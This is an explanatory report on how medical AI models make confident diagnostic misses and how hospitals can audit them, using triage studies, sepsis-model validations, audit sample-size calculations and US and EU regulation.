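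When the question offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", the 17 models chose "I don't know" on an average of 5% of the *JAMA* questions and a wrong option on 71%. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues report that adding the option can increase wrong answers, but the effect was inconsistent. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the *JAMA* questions and fell by 2 on US licensing questions. With step-by-step reasoning, wrong answers fell by 6 points on the *JAMA* questions and rose by 7 on the licensing questions. The smaller changes could easily be due to chance, since GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each collection.

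Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit" and find that it grows with model size. Higher accuracy alone can widen the gap, so this growth doesn't show that bigger models are more likely to answer when they should abstain. According to the discussion section, GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the paper's results it abstained more often than GPT-4o.

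Multiple-choice questions can offer an option to decline to answer, but in a conversation a model has to detect missing information on its own. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers cut the patient's history to 20% of the full information, the share of cases in which the models identified that they couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

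Telling a patient at home "I don't know" helps little without advice on what to do next. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for the public, has a separate category for cases where the model should ask for missing information and give brief safety precautions in the meantime. In its example, the patient would need emergency care if they reported weakness on one side of the body, but might need only self-care if they had skipped a meal and recovered quickly. This kind of abstention could help even if the clot isn't on the model's list, because a question about a swollen leg might reveal it.

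### Fixed rules around the model

A red-flag rule links a finding directly to an action. For example, if someone with chest pain is coughing up blood, the rule might send them to hospital whatever the model's top diagnosis is. Because the rule doesn't use the model's confidence, it can work even when the model assigns high confidence to a muscle strain, or identifies a clot in the lung but advises rest.

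In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system that follows the guidelines nurses use for telephone triage. GPT-5.2 reads a note about the caller, picks one of 314 guidelines and answers each of its yes-or-no questions. The questions are ordered from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the most urgent "yes" decides the advice, so the model never chooses the level of care itself. The table shows the results for 566 written cases with 14 possible levels of care.

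| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the chosen guideline | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Guideline applied question by question | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the gain came from giving the model the right guideline to read. That fits the large effect of correct explanations in the study by Wind and colleagues, but a guideline has the advantage of being available before anyone knows the diagnosis. Applying the guideline question by question added a little more gain and recorded which answer led to the advice.

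The test favoured the system, because the guidelines' publisher wrote the cases and designed each one to test a particular guideline question. GPT-5.2 alone also had to guess the publisher's fine distinctions between levels. When it only had to choose among five broad levels, it was right 67% of the time. On two outside sets of vignettes, the full system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Over half the errors on the first set were failures to answer, while most on the second were wrong levels of care. The clinical experts thought these vignettes lacked the detail the guidelines require, but many real patients' descriptions lack it too. The researchers work for Vstorm, which developed the system.

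Adding structure does not always reduce misses. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted GPT-5.2 with a more structured tool on 10,030 emergency visits from a Boston hospital's records. The structured tool asks yes-or-no questions and estimates urgency with a statistical model, while a language model writes the text. It under-triaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.2 alone. Over-triage was similar, at 27.4% for the structured tool and 29.5% for GPT-5.2. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers tested the statistical model on the same patients they had used to build it.

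Structure may have helped in one study and hurt in the other because the two systems combine findings differently. In ALLMTS, one alarming answer is enough for a high urgency rating, however many reassuring answers accompany it. The statistical model predicts an expected urgency level from all the information and rounds it, which tends to pull extreme cases towards the middle. Of the patients whom nurses had put in the most urgent of five levels, it placed 45.1% in the third level or below. GPT-5.2 put 67.1% of these patients too low, but nearly always by a single level.

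This is only a possible explanation, since the tools in the Boston comparison differed in several ways, including the language models they used. Neither tool had the vital signs that the nurses saw. Every patient in the records also ended up in hospital, so the results can't show how well either tool would reassure people who are fine.

Heerschap and colleagues also ran four simulated pulmonary embolism cases 20 times each. GPT-5.2 named the embolism as its main diagnosis in 44 of 80 runs, and the structured tool did so in 21. In another 24 runs, the structured tool wrote only "cardiopulmonary disease". Yet across 12 simulated strokes, embolisms and heart attacks, the structured tool under-triaged one case and GPT-5.2 three. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, but the results show that a tool can fail to name a condition and still send the patient to the right place.

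Rules can also work better for deciding whether to refer a patient than for deciding where. *CPGPrompt* (2026) turned guidelines on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees for a language model to follow. The system missed none of the test cases that needed referral. Its F1 score, which combines the share of such cases found with the share of referrals that were justified, was at least 0.90. With no missed cases, that means at most about 18% of its referrals were unnecessary. F1 fell to between 0.44 and 0.77 for choosing the correct type of referral.

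These rules all depend on someone reporting the finding. ALLMTS and the structured tool in Boston both treated a symptom that the record didn't mention as absent. If nobody asks the traveller about leg swelling, the leg-swelling rule returns "no". Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can answer "unknown" and can ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

### Asking what could still be dangerous

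A simpler remedy is to ask the model a follow-up question after its diagnosis, such as "Which dangerous causes haven't been ruled out yet?" Sivanathan and colleagues argue that, for triage, a system should report its confidence that the dangerous alternatives have been ruled out, rather than its confidence in the most likely diagnosis.

No published test seems to have compared results with and without this question while changing nothing else. The nearest evidence is MedSafe-Dx, but it had no comparison group without the flag, so nobody knows how much the request to look for danger contributed to the low miss rates.

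Asking could make the model list a clot it had missed or ranked low, but its advice might not change. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient with a sudden, severe headache who doesn't mention how suddenly it began. When prompted, the model lists a bleed around the brain as a possibility but still recommends routine follow-up. It would be better to ask which finding rules out each danger and whether anyone has checked for it. A fixed rule could then escalate any case where no one has checked, such as that of the traveller, who never had a D-dimer test.

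### Who pays for the extra caution?

Doctors accept many false alarms for dangerous conditions. *EarlyDx* (2026) compared AI systems with a clinician on six urgent diagnoses at hospital admission, including pulmonary embolism, stroke and sepsis. The clinician found 78% of the cases, and 44% of the clinician's flags were correct, which means about 99 false alarms for every 100 real cases. No AI system matched this balance, because each either missed too many cases or raised far more false alarms than clinicians would tolerate.

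*EarlyDx* also points to a cause in the training data. A model trained on recorded diagnoses learns to leave out dangers that nobody had confirmed when the patient was admitted, even though a doctor would want to hear about them. Adding a cautious prompt or a rule afterwards works against that training and is likely to cause more false alarms. The leading models on MedSafe-Dx already flagged more than a quarter of the patients with benign conditions.

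False alarms harm patients who get scans they don't need and patients who wait longer because the emergency department is full. Frequent abstention does similar harm. A tool that refers nine in ten patients to clinicians is safe only if the clinicians have time to see them, and if they do, the tool may add little.

Adding alarms can reduce the number of clots doctors find. Suppose Model B flags 100 of the 1,000 chest-pain patients, including 16 of the 20 with a clot, and doctors follow up 95% of the alarms. They find about 15 clots. The hospital then adds a red-flag rule that catches three more clots but flags 300 more patients in all. If doctors still follow up 95% of the alarms, they find about 18 clots. If the extra alarms lead them to ignore a quarter at random, they find only about 14, after following up 300 patients instead of 95. The rule finds more clots only if doctors follow up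 more than 80% of the alarms.

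## How can a system in use be audited for confident misses?

A hospital can check a model's alarms to count how many were false. A missed clot appears in the log only as a benign diagnosis, so an audit has to find those patients another way.

### Decisions to make before looking at results

An auditor who wants to know how often a chest-pain tool misses dangerous conditions could work in this order:

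1. Name the dangerous conditions and the symptoms that bring patients in with them, such as pulmonary embolism in people with chest pain or breathlessness.
2. Fix the confidence threshold, for example 90%, and state which confidence figure it applies to.
3. Obtain a reference standard that doesn't depend on the model.
4. Count the misses for each condition and each group of patients.
5. Have clinicians review every high-confidence error.
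6. Repeat the audit after every update to the model.

The second step can be difficult because a tool may not log a confidence figure. If the vendor still offers the same version, the auditor can instead run each stored case through it several times and measure how often its answers agree.

The third step rules out some evidence that is easy to collect. If doctors order a scan only when the model suggests a clot, the scans will confirm many of the clots it flagged but reveal few of those it missed. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model silently, so that doctors choose tests without seeing its output. Auditors also need to check the labels, because faulty labels distorted the miss rates in the first version of MedSafe-Dx.

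Counting misses separately for each patient group matters because an overall average can hide a group with a high miss rate. Suppose a model misses embolisms in 12 of the 400 patients who have them, or 3%. If 60 of those patients are over 75 and six of the misses are among them, the miss rate is 10% in that group and under 2% in everyone else.

Clinicians reviewing an error need to find its cause as well as confirm the diagnosis. For example, nobody may have recorded a patient's swollen leg, or the model may have had that information and given it too little weight. These problems have different remedies, and a hospital can fix only the missing record itself.

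*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a broader procedure, with five stages adapted from an earlier framework. The auditor defines the system's intended use and possible harms (scoping), identifies the components that could cause errors (mapping), gathers the documents (artifact collection), tests the system (testing) and decides what to change (reflection). Testing includes comparing subgroups and deliberately trying to make the system fail.

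Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a *failure mode*, a tendency to fail under certain conditions. They also count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way. Their example is a classifier that recognises skin cancer by the surgeon's pen marks on the skin. It could be right about every marked tumour in a test and then call an unmarked one harmless.

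Liu and colleagues borrow a method from engineering, *failure modes and effects analysis*, to decide which failures to tackle first. A missed embolism would rank high because it can kill and may go unnoticed. The method helps auditors think through the risks, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is incomplete and hard to reproduce, and they don't treat it as proof that a system is acceptable.

The last step, repeating the audit, is easier if the hospital keeps a fixed set of cases with known diagnoses. It can run the old and new versions of the model on them and compare the answers patient by patient. A new version that corrects ten misses and introduces five makes fewer misses overall, but clinicians still need to review the five new ones.

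### Patients who go home without a test

Even a careful audit can undercount misses, because doctors rarely test patients they send home. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a confident benign diagnosis and they all go home. Twenty of them have the dangerous condition, and five of those return to the same hospital. The hospital's records show that 0.5% of the benign diagnoses were wrong, when the true figure is 2%. The other 15 patients may have gone to another hospital, recovered without treatment or died at home.

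The bias can be worst for the most confident answers. If doctors test patients with a benign diagnosis only when the model's confidence is below 90%, the test results will contain no misses made with higher confidence. Doctors who trust the model more will test fewer of these patients and find fewer misses, which makes the model look safer.

A hospital could test a random sample of the patients it sends home, but this would do some harm. If half of people without a clot have a raised D-dimer, as in the earlier example, testing 200 patients would lead to scans for about 98 people without a clot. Telephoning the 200 after three months would do less harm, but it would miss clots that cleared up unnoticed. If follow-up found every case, the estimate would be unbiased but imprecise. It would be based on about four cases in 200, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 5%.

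### Linking a benign diagnosis to a later admission

*Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) describes a way to look for misses in large sets of existing records. The analyst chooses a symptom, such as dizziness, and a dangerous disease, such as stroke, that doctors can mistake for something milder. The analyst then counts how often patients who received a benign diagnosis for dizziness were admitted for stroke soon afterward.

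The analysis can look back or forward in time. Looking back starts with patients admitted for stroke and checks what doctors had told them in the preceding weeks. Looking forward starts with patients sent home with benign dizziness and counts later strokes. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* suggests looking back to find the symptom-disease pairs that cause the most harm, then looking forward to monitor them.

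Some of those strokes would have happened anyway, so the analyst needs a comparison. Suppose 10,000 people are sent home with a diagnosis of benign dizziness. Forty have a stroke in the first 30 days, and about ten do in each 30-day period after that. Most of the 30 extra strokes in the first period had probably already begun or given warning at the first visit. The study of missed strokes instead compared stroke patients' symptoms at earlier visits with those expected from a control group.

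To audit a model, the hospital would link each first visit to the model's logged answer and confidence. It could then count the early strokes that followed a benign answer given with confidence above the threshold. Clinicians would still have to read those records, because SPADE cannot show whether the model or the doctor was at fault.

Insurance records can show when a patient returns to a different hospital. *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* applied the look-back method to claims from a private US insurer whose database covers more than 75 million people. But claims data leave out anyone with a different insurer or none, and a person who dies at home without a diagnosis may never appear as a case. The method also works better for diseases that soon put patients in hospital than for slow-growing cancers.

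### Choosing which records to read

A hospital can start sooner with *electronic triggers*, rules that search its records for warning signs of a missed diagnosis. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) used two triggers, admission within 72 hours of leaving the emergency department and transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of admission to an ordinary ward. Emergency physicians read 288 of the flagged records and found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 39 (13.5%).

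At five minutes a record, one physician would need about 45 minutes to find each missed opportunity among the returning patients and 27 minutes among the transfers. That is a manageable workload, but the triggers can't be used to calculate a miss rate because they don't cover patients who never came back. The physicians also agreed with each other on only 82% of the records.

Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini could do the first reading. Newer models have since overtaken these. Sonnet 4 found 86% of the missed opportunities among returning patients but only 56% among the transfers. GPT-5 mini agreed with individual physicians more than any other model but found only 10 of the 39 missed opportunities. Agreement is a poor measure here because a reviewer who answered "no" for every record would match the final verdict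 86.5% of the time.

With the best model for each group, a physician could have skipped about half the reading and still found at least 80% of the missed opportunities. That estimate is optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same records. An auditor should avoid using the audited model, or a closely related one, as the reviewer because it may repeat the same mistake.

### How many patients does an audit need?

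An audit that finds no misses may simply have been too small. If a model misses a share p of dangerous cases, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 patients with the condition and no misses among them. If 2% of patients with the symptom have the condition, the auditor must follow 15,000 patients with the symptom. A hospital that sees 20 of these patients a day would need about two years, and the vendor might replace the model several times in that period.

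Even a few misses raise the bound considerably.

| Misses among 300 patients with the condition | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Three hundred cases is also a bare minimum. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% is well within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss, so an audit of that size would usually fail to show that the model meets the limit. Each condition and each patient group needs its own 300 cases, so checking for missed embolisms in five age groups would take at least 1,500 embolism cases.

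By the same calculation, a model that missed none of the 25 embolisms on MedSafe-Dx could still have a miss rate of up to about 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 missed none of the 500 most dangerous cases, which lowers the bound to 0.6%, though only for simulated patients.

Hospitals could pool their data to reach these numbers. They could also collect 300 confirmed embolisms from old records and run the model on the doctors' notes from the first visit. This needs far fewer patients, but it again leaves out the embolisms that nobody diagnosed. A doctor who suspected a clot will also have recorded the swollen leg, which makes the model's task easier.

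### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

The Epic Sepsis Model shows the risk of auditing late. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released it in 2018 to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation from Michigan. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its positive results were correct. Its AUROC was only 0.63.

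The model missed two in three patients with sepsis and flagged about eight patients for every real case. *Transforming sepsis management* gives a figure of about 109 alerts per true case. Both figures can be right, because one patient can trigger many alerts and few alerts come just before sepsis begins.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

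Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

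The score threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, which is a strong argument for auditing a model locally.

Even the 60% detection rate is generous, because it leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model detected about 42% of cases.

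The reference standard also depended partly on what doctors did. A patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the count left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert could also prompt those orders, making it more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They also found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group.

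Many hospitals may not monitor their AI systems at all. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not watch continuously for changes in performance.

### Physicians check a language model in Kenya

Audits of language models in everyday use have begun to appear. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version of AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o, at Penda Health's 16 clinics. Clinicians used it in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024, and physicians reviewed 1,469 of them.

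The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). In 37 of these, the tool had omitted a critical possible diagnosis. The clinicians' own first notes omitted one in 230 consultations, so the tool often added something they had missed. But clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

The 37 omissions amount to 2.5% of the consultations, but this isn't a miss rate because nobody established how many of the 1,469 patients had a dangerous condition. The reviewers could judge only from what the clinicians had written, and the audit didn't measure the model's confidence. A follow-up could contact a random sample of patients to estimate how many had a dangerous condition. It could also rerun the stored cases to measure confidence, as long as GPT-4o remained available.

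*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a later version of the tool in the same clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital.

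The trial is reassuring about common problems, but 9,691 patients were too few for firm conclusions about rare ones. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers also examined 1,000 outputs that carried the tool's most serious warning and considered 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This sample helped check the warnings the tool gave, but it excluded dangerous conditions that triggered no such warning.

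### What do US and EU rules require?

US law exempts some software for clinicians from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of that exemption in January 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation from March, lists four conditions that exempt software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
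- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision instead of directing it.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation independently.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain description of the data, the method and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the output include relevant unknowns about the patient. These recommendations don't mention calibration or miss rates, although a developer could report both under validation.

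Software that gives a single diagnosis fails the third condition. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a tool that may show a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". For the traveller, whether such a tool could leave out a clot depends on what "highly improbable" means. Most people would call a 2% chance of a clot improbable, but it is enough to justify a test, and an overconfident model would underestimate that chance.

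Software that looks for a stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician remains a medical device, because it supports a time-critical decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A tool that lists possible causes of a headache for a doctor to use at a routine appointment might therefore be exempt, even though leaving a brain haemorrhage off that list could be as harmful as a failed alert.

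The exemption covers only tools for health professionals, and Covington notes that the new guidance doesn't address tools for consumers. But existing policies still apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device, according to FDA's summary page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Whether a general chatbot meets that definition depends largely on whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment.

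Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. This requirement helps only after someone has discovered a miss and linked it to the software.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them. National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

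As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions and to monitor them after release. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal misses, so a hospital would still need to ask for the miss rate for each dangerous condition. The new duties don't apply yet, but the EU's separate medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products on the market and report serious incidents.
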